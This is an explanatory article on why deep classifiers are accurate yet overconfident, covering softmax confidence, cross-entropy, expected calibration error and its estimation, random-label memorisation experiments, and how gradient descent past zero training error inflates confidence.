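# Why deep networks can be accurate but overconfident, and why fitting noise often does little harm

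## What accuracy, confidence and calibration measure

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many image and text classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple mathematical operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training goes through labelled examples repeatedly and adjusts each parameter to improve the fit. The trained network gives a probability with each class it predicts, and in medical diagnosis or driverless cars that probability may matter as much as the class itself.

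A network with enough parameters to fit every training label, including wrong ones, often classifies new examples well, which is surprising given older statistical intuition. Yet the probabilities it assigns to its predictions tend to be too high. For example, perhaps only 85% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence are right. Whether such a network has fitted its data too closely therefore depends on whether one measures its accuracy or how well its confidence matches that accuracy.

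### From logits to confidence

Suppose a network has to tell cats, dogs and foxes apart. For one photograph its last layer produces three raw scores, the logits: 2 for cat, 1 for dog, 0 for fox. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability (cat), and the confidence is that probability, 0.665.

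The ratio of two of these probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_i/p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the differences between them but not their order. Doubled logits of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The prediction is still cat, but the confidence is twenty percentage points higher for the same photograph. Larger multipliers push the confidence towards 1 (unless two classes tie for first place), and multipliers near zero push it towards $1/K$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this to correct confidence through temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen on examples kept out of training.

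### Three measures, computed by hand

Take $n$ test examples. For example $i$, let $y_i$ be the true class, $\hat y_i$ the predicted class and $p_i(y_i)$ the probability that the network gave to the true class. Classification error is the share of wrong predictions:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i \neq y_i)$$

Cross-entropy, or negative log-likelihood (NLL), uses the probabilities:

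$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a share $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compares the accuracy of each bin with its mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

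$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Ten invented predictions on a two-class problem are enough to try all three.

| Bin | Predictions | Confidence of each | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| Lower | 6 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.133 |

Three of the ten predictions are wrong, so the classification error is 0.30. The true class received probability 0.9 three times, 0.1 once, 0.8 four times and 0.2 twice. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.105, 2.303, 0.223 and 1.609, so the cross-entropy is (3 × 0.105 + 2.303 + 4 × 0.223 + 2 × 1.609) / 10 = 0.673. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.150 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.14.

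With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the logits takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, and doubling them squares the odds.

| Logits multiplied by | Confidence, upper and lower bin | Classification error | Cross-entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.750 and 0.667 | 0.30 | 0.607 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.900 and 0.800 | 0.30 | 0.673 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.988 and 0.941 | 0.30 | 1.035 | 0.26 |

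The same seven predictions are right in every row. Halving makes the confidence in each bin exactly equal to its accuracy, which rarely happens with real data, and 0.607 is the lowest cross-entropy that any multiplier can reach on these ten examples. Doubling raises cross-entropy mostly through the wrong predictions. The single one in the upper bin then contributes 4.41 to a total of 10.35. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts this sensitivity among the drawbacks of cross-entropy: one confident mistake can dominate the average, a probability of zero on the true class makes it infinite, and some of the apparent mistakes in real test sets are wrong labels. Cross-entropy also combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so a high value does not show which of them is poor.

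A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, the two quantities that ECE compares. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it. Both bins in the original example are below the diagonal, at (0.9, 0.75) and (0.8, 0.667). The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

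### Why cross-entropy favours the true probabilities

Given how easily cross-entropy explodes, one might ask why anyone trains with it. The main theoretical reason is that it is a strictly proper loss. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. (Statisticians also speak of scoring rules.)

In the two-class case the proof takes a line of calculus. Let class 1 occur with true probability $p$, and let the model report $q$. The expected cross-entropy is

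$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The derivative is negative for $q$ below $p$ and positive above it, so $L$ has a single minimum, at $q = p$. With more than two classes, the expected loss from reporting $q$ is $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k/q_k)$ higher than from reporting the true probabilities $p$. This difference is zero only when $q = p$.

If the true probability of a class is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected cross-entropy of 0.611, reporting 0.9 gives 0.765, and reporting 0.99 gives 1.389. All three forecasts pick the more likely class and are wrong 30% of the time. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that classification error is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible classification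 error with badly wrong probabilities.

The guarantee holds in expectation over fresh draws from the true distribution. But most inputs in a training set appear only once, with one label, and the best score on that set comes from giving that label a probability of 1.

### Calibrated, informative and correct

Low ECE is easy to achieve on its own. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless. The same is true of any model that always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of each class. With ten equally common classes, such a model has a confidence of 0.1, an accuracy of 10% and an ECE of zero. Cross-entropy distinguishes these models from better ones. On the dogs and cats, the constant 0.5 has a cross-entropy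 of 0.693, while a model that always gives the likelier animal a probability of 0.8, and is right 80% of the time, has 0.500. Both models are calibrated, so the difference is due to refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible correction to the probabilities.

Calibration is still useful for making decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. If they know the true chance of rain, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. If they know only a calibrated forecast, applying the same rule to the forecast is still the best they can do. If the forecast is overconfident, the rule is no longer guaranteed to be best, and they would have to correct the forecast themselves before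 using it.

Any model that gives the true probability for each input is calibrated, but a calibrated model can give wrong probabilities for individual inputs. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives an example in which a calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. Everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, while only 20% of another subgroup does. Even a calibrated classifier that is as accurate as any classifier could be can have this problem. Suppose the inputs that receive 0.7 are an equal mix of cases whose true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.85. The classifier is calibrated at 0.7 and picks the likelier class every time, but its probability is wrong for every one of these inputs.

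It is usually impossible to check directly the stronger requirement that each prediction match the true probability for its input, because the data contain only labels, typically one per input. Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because calibration is measured over groups of days and each forecaster groups that day with different ones.

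With more than two classes, calibration can be defined more or less strictly. ECE as computed above tests top-label calibration, which concerns only the predicted class. Classwise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to be right when that class is considered separately, and joint calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a medical system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The choice of treatment may depend on the 10% figure, which top-label ECE does not test.

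### What goes wrong when one estimates ECE

The binned formula estimates the average gap between each exact confidence value and the accuracy at that value. A network's confidences vary continuously, so most values occur at most once, and accuracy can't be estimated from a single prediction. Binning avoids this problem by grouping predictions with similar confidence, but the grouping can introduce error into the estimate.

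Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy push the ECE estimate up. A calibrated model that makes ten predictions at 0.7 gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Otherwise the bin shows a gap, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in different bins cannot cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions in 15 bins each time, and found that the binned estimate was systematically too high. The same problem affects the upper bin of the worked example, since a model that is right 90% of the time gets at least one of four predictions wrong 34% of the time.

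Wide bins have the opposite effect. They can make calibration error look too small, because overconfidence in one part of a bin can cancel out underconfidence in another. Kumar and colleagues measured an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after recalibrating it. With 15 bins, they estimated its calibration error at about 0.02, but finer bins revealed that the true error was at least twice as high. With a finite sample, reducing one bias tends to increase the other. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions work better than bins of equal width. The choice of bins can also affect which recalibration method looks best. Across ten networks, the usual ECE led to the same choice of method as their reference estimate only three times, compared with seven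 for a version with adaptive bins.

ECE is hard to estimate partly because a tiny change in a model's reports can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common inputs, one with label 0 every time and one with label 1. A model that reports 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the reports change to 0.4999 and 0.5001, the true ECE rises from 0 to almost 0.5. The binned ECE then depends on whether the number of bins is odd, so that a middle bin contains both reports, or even, so that a boundary at 0.5 separates them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the squared form of the error can be uniformly consistent, that is, sure to come close for every distribution once the sample is large enough. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a miscalibrated predictor can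 also have a lower expected ECE than one that reports the true probabilities.

Newer estimators are less likely to overstate calibration error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) learns a correction to the model's probabilities on one part of the data and measures on the rest how much the correction lowers a suitable loss. The result is, on average, a lower bound on the true calibration error. The tests used tasks with known calibration error, built from 176 two-class models. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data gave values that were too high in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the versions of the new method. Many of the models were already nearly calibrated, and upward bias does the most harm in such cases.

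The old ECE formula works well enough for large gaps. With 15 bins and 10,000 test examples, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of at most ½√(15/10,000), or about 0.02, by chance alone. An ECE of 0.10 on such a test set therefore indicates real miscalibration, but a difference in ECE of half a percentage point between two networks may be due to chance.

### Terms for fitting too closely

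A model overfits when it follows chance patterns in its training data so closely that it performs worse on new data. It interpolates when it fits every training label, including wrong or random ones, and it is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to do so. Explicit regularisation deliberately restrains fitting. One example is weight decay, which penalises large weights, the parameters that multiply a network's inputs and intermediate values.

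Fitting noisy labels exactly used to count as overfitting almost by definition, but in some cases, called benign overfitting, the error on new data still approaches the best possible. Whether a model has overfitted also depends on the measure used. If the last part of a training run only doubled the logits of the ten predictions above, the model would have overfitted by cross-entropy, which would rise from 0.673 to 1.035, but not by classification error, which would stay the same.

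## The 2017 experiments that posed the puzzle

For a long time, researchers usually explained why a trained classifier works on new data by saying that its small size or explicit regularisation had kept it from fitting its training data too freely. Two conference papers from 2017 made this explanation hard to maintain for deep networks. One was about accuracy, and the other proposed a link between confidence and accuracy.

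### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016; presented at ICLR 2017) trained ordinary image classifiers on labels that carried no information. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They gave each training photograph a random class, so a dog might be labeled "airplane", and then trained the networks with the same settings as for the true labels.

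The networks fitted between 99.3% and 100% of the random labels, even though there was nothing to learn from them. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks classified about 10% of the test photographs correctly, which is chance level. They had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 per training image.

Networks could also fit meaningless images. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each photograph in a different order in one test, and replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance in another. Inception, a convolutional network (a type designed for images, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture), still fitted the training set perfectly. It began to fit noise sooner than random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than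 photographs of the same kind of object do.

The researchers also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set whatever the share of random labels, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. When only some labels were random, the networks therefore learned from the true labels and memorised the random ones in the same training run.

ImageNet is a harder case, with 1.28 million training photographs and a hundred times as many classes. A larger version of Inception fitted 95.2% of the random labels without tuning for the new task and classified 0.11% of the test photographs correctly.

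### Removing the regularisers

Zhang and colleagues ran most of the random-label tests without explicit regularisation. They then trained on the true labels with and without it, to see how much it contributed to test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they used weight decay and random cropping, a form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The table gives accuracies in per cent. AlexNet is an older convolutional network, and the plain networks have fully connected layers with no special design for images.

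| Network | Test: crops and weight decay | Test: weight decay only | Test: neither | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.05 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | – | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 81.22 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
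| Plain network, one hidden layer | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With the true labels, every network fitted at least 99.8% of its training set, regardless of regularisation. Removing weight decay lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point or less in networks trained without crops. The choice of network mattered far more. The plain network with three hidden layers has slightly more parameters than Inception and fitted the training data equally well, but its test accuracy was 33 percentage points lower when both were trained without regularisers.

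On ImageNet, regularisation made a larger difference. Test accuracy was 77.84% with data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), 72.95% with augmentation alone, and 59.80% with none of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good performance on new data. Whether it is necessary depends on what counts as good. The network trained without any of the three was far more accurate than chance (0.1%), but its error rate was almost double that of the network trained with all three, at 40% compared with 22%.

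The random-label experiments provide the evidence that regularisation is insufficient. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay switched on. AlexNet was an exception, as it did not fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

### Why capacity alone could not explain the accuracy

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical treatment of learning from examples, limits the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the model class, which is roughly the flexibility of the whole set of functions that a model can represent. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign two labels in every possible combination. Another, Rademacher complexity, closely resembles the random-label experiment. Toss a coin to give each of the $n$ training inputs a label $\sigma_i$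 of $+1$ or $-1$, find the function $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ that agrees best with these labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of tosses:

$$R = \text{average over tosses of}\ \max_{h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}}\ \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

If the functions output $+1$ or $-1$ and the class can fit any labels at all, this complexity is 1, its maximum. A typical bound on test error adds the complexity to the training error. A network that interpolates has zero training error, so the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because no classifier's test error can exceed 1.

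Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and only $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. Their proof first uses $d$ weights to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that all $n$ numbers are different. It then sorts the numbers so that $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$ and places one threshold $b_j$ just below each $x_j$ and above the number before it. Hidden unit $j$ outputs $\max(x - b_j, 0)$, so it is zero for every input that comes before $x_j$. One can then choose the output weight of unit 1 to get the first label right, the weight of unit 2 to get the second right without changing the first, and so on. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, about 102,000 weights are enough, and the smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

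The functions that training can reach are not a simple class either, even if they are only a small part of what a network can represent. Zhang and colleagues call the size of this part the effective capacity in their 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why the capacity explanation can't be defended by saying that training reaches only this part. If the reachable functions were a simple class, training error and test error would have to be close whatever the labels were. On random labels the test error is bound to be about 90%, so the training error would have to be high as well, but it was close to zero.

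Measures based on the training algorithm have a similar problem. Uniform stability, for example, is the most that replacing one training example could change the loss. It is a worst case over all possible data, so it is the same for true and random labels. But for Inception without regularisers, the gap between training and test error is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

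None of this contradicts a theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a simple model class is needed to *guarantee* good performance under every possible distribution of data, but a network can perform well on the distributions that actually occur without such a guarantee. They also report machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin's remark that the experiments do not yet exclude bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on the margin by which a classifier separates the classes. The experiments do exclude explanations that refer only to the network and its training procedure, because both were identical in the two cases.

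Neyshabur and colleagues had already trained networks of increasing size and found that test error kept falling after the networks were large enough to fit every training label. But the random-label test of Zhang and colleagues was simple and hard to argue with, and their paper won a best paper award at ICLR. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, researchers had been cautiously optimistic that they would find the sense in which trained networks are simple. The post describes its own title as a bit of an exaggeration. One commenter asked whether networks trained on random labels are uncertain on test data or confidently wrong. We cannot tell from the tables of Zhang and colleagues, which report only accuracy.

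### From calibrated networks to overconfident ones

Also in 2017, Guo and colleagues examined the confidence of image classifiers and compared their findings with an older result. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) had tested ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training examples each. Several methods gave distorted probabilities, but the neural networks' reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely. Correcting the networks' probabilities afterwards helped little and sometimes made them slightly worse.

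Guo and colleagues found that newer networks no longer behaved like this. Their main example compares LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network whose design dates from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, which has shortcuts that carry information past groups of layers. Both classify images from CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The results below are for these two networks and three other modern ones.

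| Network (number of layers) | Classification error | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (5) | 44.92% | 4.85% | 1.66 |
| ResNet (110) | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.50 |
| ResNet with stochastic depth (110) | 24.91% | 12.67% | 1.12 |
| Wide ResNet (32) | 28.00% | 15.00% | 1.34 |
| DenseNet (40) | 26.45% | 10.37% | 1.01 |

The ResNet makes far fewer mistakes than LeNet, but its ECE is more than three times as high. Chance could account for an ECE of only about 2% on a test set of this size, and both values are well above that, so LeNet is miscalibrated too. The miscalibration is overconfidence. The Wide ResNet, for example, has a mean confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%.

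The ResNet has a worse ECE than LeNet but a slightly lower cross-entropy, because its higher accuracy more than makes up for its worse calibration. Its cross-entropy of 1.50 means that it gave the true class a probability of 0.22 as a geometric average. The figure for LeNet is 0.19, even though LeNet gets 17 percentage points fewer photographs right. After temperature scaling the ResNet's cross-entropy is 1.04, so the scale of its logits had hidden much of what it had learned.

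Among the modern networks in the table, higher accuracy does not always come with worse calibration. A ResNet trained with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, is more accurate and better calibrated than the ordinary ResNet, and so is the DenseNet. On CIFAR-10, where all the networks make fewer mistakes, LeNet has an ECE of 3.02% and the ResNet 4.60%, a much smaller difference.

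The comparison with 2005 is also imperfect. The older problems had two classes instead of 100, and their inputs were mostly tables of measurements. For their diagrams, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and picked the best-calibrated one for each problem, which gave those networks an advantage over a single network whose settings were chosen for accuracy. LeNet is the better comparison, since it was trained and tested on the same photographs as the ResNet, but the two differ in much more than depth.

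### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied four of these differences separately to find out which mattered. They plotted the results without giving the ECE values, so only the direction of each effect is certain.

The depth experiment trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 with 64 filters in each layer and varied the number of layers. The width experiment fixed the number of layers at 14 and varied the number of filters in each layer. Adding layers or filters could reduce the classification error, but it substantially increased the expected calibration error (ECE). Even the smallest of these networks was somewhat miscalibrated.

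Batch normalisation makes deep networks easier to train by rescaling the values inside them, using the average and spread of those values over the small group of examples being processed. In a six-layer convolutional network, it slightly improved accuracy but made calibration worse, at both high and low learning rates (which set the size of each training step). Guo and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to pinpoint how batch normalisation had this effect.

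The weight-decay test used a 110-layer ResNet. Too little or too much weight decay increased the classification error, but calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. This result suggests that networks are overconfident partly because researchers tune regularisation for accuracy. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used at most a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years.

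### A training run in which cross-entropy rose and error fell

Guo and colleagues also tracked a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth as it trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 epochs, or passes through the training data, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and both test error and test cross-entropy immediately dropped. Test cross-entropy then rose for the rest of the run, while test error fell from 29% to 27%.

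Probabilistic overfitting is a rise in cross-entropy on new data while classification error stays level or falls. Cross-entropy can rise even when the network makes fewer mistakes, because each mistake adds more to it when the network is more confident. Guo and colleagues suggested that this happens once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, since it can then reduce its training loss further by raising its confidence. The supplement to their paper supports this explanation by showing that, as training went on, the network's probabilities became more concentrated on single classes and the temperature needed to correct them rose.

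A fall in error of two percentage points on 10,000 test images means about 200 more correct predictions, more than one would expect from chance in the choice of test images. The cause is less clear. Guo and colleagues wrote that overfitting to cross-entropy was "beneficial to classification accuracy", but one run shows only that the two changes happened together. They cut the learning rate a second time at epoch 375, while cross-entropy was overfitting, and that may have contributed to the gain in accuracy.

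Guo and colleagues then connected the run to the random-label paper, in which Zhang and colleagues had found that large networks with little regularisation could be accurate, apparently against the expectations of learning theory. Guo and colleagues proposed that such networks may still overfit, but that "overfitting manifests in probabilistic error rather than classification error". On this view, the older intuition that large models overfit was partly right, and researchers had missed the overfitting because they measured only accuracy.

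### How well the link holds up

Guo and colleagues stated that they could not claim causality for the factors they had identified. Their four tests support a slightly stronger claim, because in each they deliberately changed one factor and calibration changed with it. But a wider or deeper network also differs in how fast it fits the training data and how large its logits become, and the tests do not show which of these differences matters. They also tested each factor on only one kind of network, whereas *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) measured calibration on 117,702 architectures. The split between loss and performance also occurs outside image classification. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a language model often kept getting better at its tasks long after its validation loss had started to rise.

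Overfitting sometimes lowers classification accuracy too. Zhang and colleagues recorded each ImageNet network's best test accuracy during training as well as its final one. Accuracy fell from a peak of 63.16% to 59.80% without regularisers, and from 72.57% to 67.18% with weight decay alone. Choosing the best result on the test set inflates the peak figure, but with 50,000 test images this probably explains only a small part of the fall. On CIFAR-10, the researchers saw no benefit from stopping training early. Overfitting therefore leaves accuracy unharmed in some training runs, but this is not a general rule about large networks.

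Even a model too small to memorise its data can be overconfident. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the data follow a logistic model and there are many more examples, $n$, than parameters, $d$. With Gaussian inputs and no regularisation, they proved that when $n$ and $d$ are both large, the model is still overconfident at every confidence level above one half. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to $d/n$.

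The 2005 study, in which logistic regression was well calibrated, does not necessarily contradict this. Its problems had between 16 and 200 inputs for 4,000 examples, so $d/n$ was at most 0.05, and a gap of that order would be hard to see in a reliability diagram with ten bins. Overparameterisation may therefore increase an overconfidence that smaller models already have. Depth also seems unnecessary for overconfidence, since Guo and colleagues reported an ECE of 8.02% for a three-layer network trained on about 9,000 news articles to sort them into 20 categories.

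The largest gap in the 2017 account is that it does not explain accuracy. Even if overfitting appears mainly in the probabilities, it is unclear why a network that can memorise 50,000 random labels learns, when given true ones, a function that ranks the correct class first on most new photographs. Excessive confidence explains why the logits are too large, but not why they are usually in the right order. Guo and colleagues left the question of why the same changes improved accuracy and damaged calibration to future work.

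## How training past zero error makes a network overconfident

Guo and colleagues suggested that growing confidence keeps lowering the training loss. A two-class classifier is enough to show why, and how growing confidence affects the loss on new data. For linear classifiers, there is also a theorem about how fast the confidence grows.

### Why the loss keeps falling after the last mistake

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. The sign of this difference gives the predicted class, and its size $s$ gives the confidence, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$ for a correct prediction and $\ln(1+e^{s})$ for a wrong one. Since $\ln(1+e^{s}) = \ln(1+e^{-s}) + s$, the cross-entropy of a wrong prediction is exactly $s$ higher than that of a correct prediction made with the same confidence.

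The loss on a correct prediction shrinks as $s$ grows but never reaches zero. So if a network gets every training example right, larger scores always lower its training loss. The simplest way to get larger scores is to increase the weights. In a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, doubling all the weights doubles every score without changing any predicted class.

On new data, some predictions are wrong. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time and all its scores have size $s$. Its test loss is

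$$0.9\ln(1+e^{-s}) + 0.1\ln(1+e^{s}) = \ln(1+e^{-s}) + 0.1\,s$$

The table compares this with the loss on training data, where the scores have the same size but every prediction is right.

| Score size $s$ | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.507 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

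Test accuracy is 90% in every row. The derivative of the test loss is $0.1 - 1/(1+e^{s})$, which is zero when $e^s = 9$, or $s = 2.2$, where the confidence is 0.9, the same as the accuracy. For larger $s$, the first term of the test loss soon becomes negligible, and the rest is close to a straight line whose slope is the error rate. The ECE approaches the 10% error rate but can't exceed it, because confidence can't exceed 1. The training loss falls with every row of the table, so you can't tell from it that training should have stopped at $s = 2.2$.

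### How fast the weights grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to a linear classifier if this goes on indefinitely. They assumed that the training data are linearly separable, which means that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. They also assumed ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. After $t$ steps, the vector of weights is

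$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example. The residual $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than $\ln \ln t$. If the learning rate is small enough, neither it nor the starting weights affect the direction the weights converge to. In a version for more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector, which grows like $\ln t$.

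The logarithm appears even with one weight $w$ and one training example whose score is $w$. For large scores the loss is close to $e^{-w}$, so gradient descent increases $w$ at a rate of about $e^{-w}$. The solution of $dw/dt = e^{-w}$ is $w = \ln(t + c)$ for some constant $c$. Each increase in the score slows the next, but the score never stops growing. The loss falls as about $1/t$, and Soudry and colleagues proved the same rate for the general linear case.

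The direction of the weights depends on the examples that are hardest to classify. An example with score $m$ on the correct side contributes to each step roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. If two examples have scores $g$ and $2g$, where $g$ grows with the length of the weight vector, the harder one contributes 2.7 times as much as the easier one at $g = 1$ and about 22,000 times as much at $g = 10$. After long training, practically every step is a combination of the few examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors. The weight vector grows so long that its starting value no longer matters, and it becomes a combination of support vectors too, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution.

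The direction of the weight vector alone decides which class the classifier predicts, and for a given direction, the vector's length sets the confidence. The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, while the training loss shrinks like $1/t$, so the boundary can still be moving when the training loss is already tiny.

### Why the test loss rises while accuracy may improve

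The maximum-margin classifier makes no mistakes on the training data, but it usually makes some on new data. Let $u$ be the score that $\hat w$ gives a new example, counted as positive if it is on the correct side. After $t$ steps the actual score is about $u \ln t$. If $u$ is positive, the loss on this example goes to zero. If $u$ is negative, the loss approaches $|u| \ln t$. Averaging over new examples gives

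$$\text{test loss} \approx \ln t \times \text{average of}\ \max(0, -u)$$

The average is a fixed positive number as long as $\hat w$ misclassifies some of the data, so the test loss grows logarithmically. On a finite validation set, a single example on the wrong side of the maximum-margin boundary is enough to cause this growth. If the scores in the 90% example grow like $\ln t$, the test loss is about 0.69 after a thousand steps and 1.38 after a million.

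Accuracy may improve in the meantime because the direction is still changing. Fewer mistakes lower the loss, but often by less than the growing scores raise it. If the error rate in the two-class example falls from 12% to 9% while $s$ rises from 5 to 10, the test loss rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The error rate would have to fall to about 6% for the loss to stay the same.

Soudry and colleagues expected the error to improve "for many datasets", but did not guarantee it. Their theorem establishes where the boundary ends up, but not whether a larger margin on the training data leads to fewer mistakes on new data. The rise in test loss does not depend on assuming that it does.

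### Two training runs on CIFAR-10

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual, without regularisation and with a constant learning rate. The theorem does not cover this network, but they wanted to see whether it would behave similarly. The norm in the table is the Euclidean length of the last layer's weights.

| Epoch | Norm | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
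|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The norm doubled while the number of epochs rose eightyfold, roughly the slow growth the theory predicts. The training loss fell by a factor of about 3,300, which is faster than $1/t$. The validation loss more than doubled, even though the validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. At epoch 4,000, dividing the validation loss by the validation error rate gives an average loss of about 13 per mistake, if the correct predictions contribute almost nothing. A loss of 13 means that the network gave the true class a probability of about two in a million.

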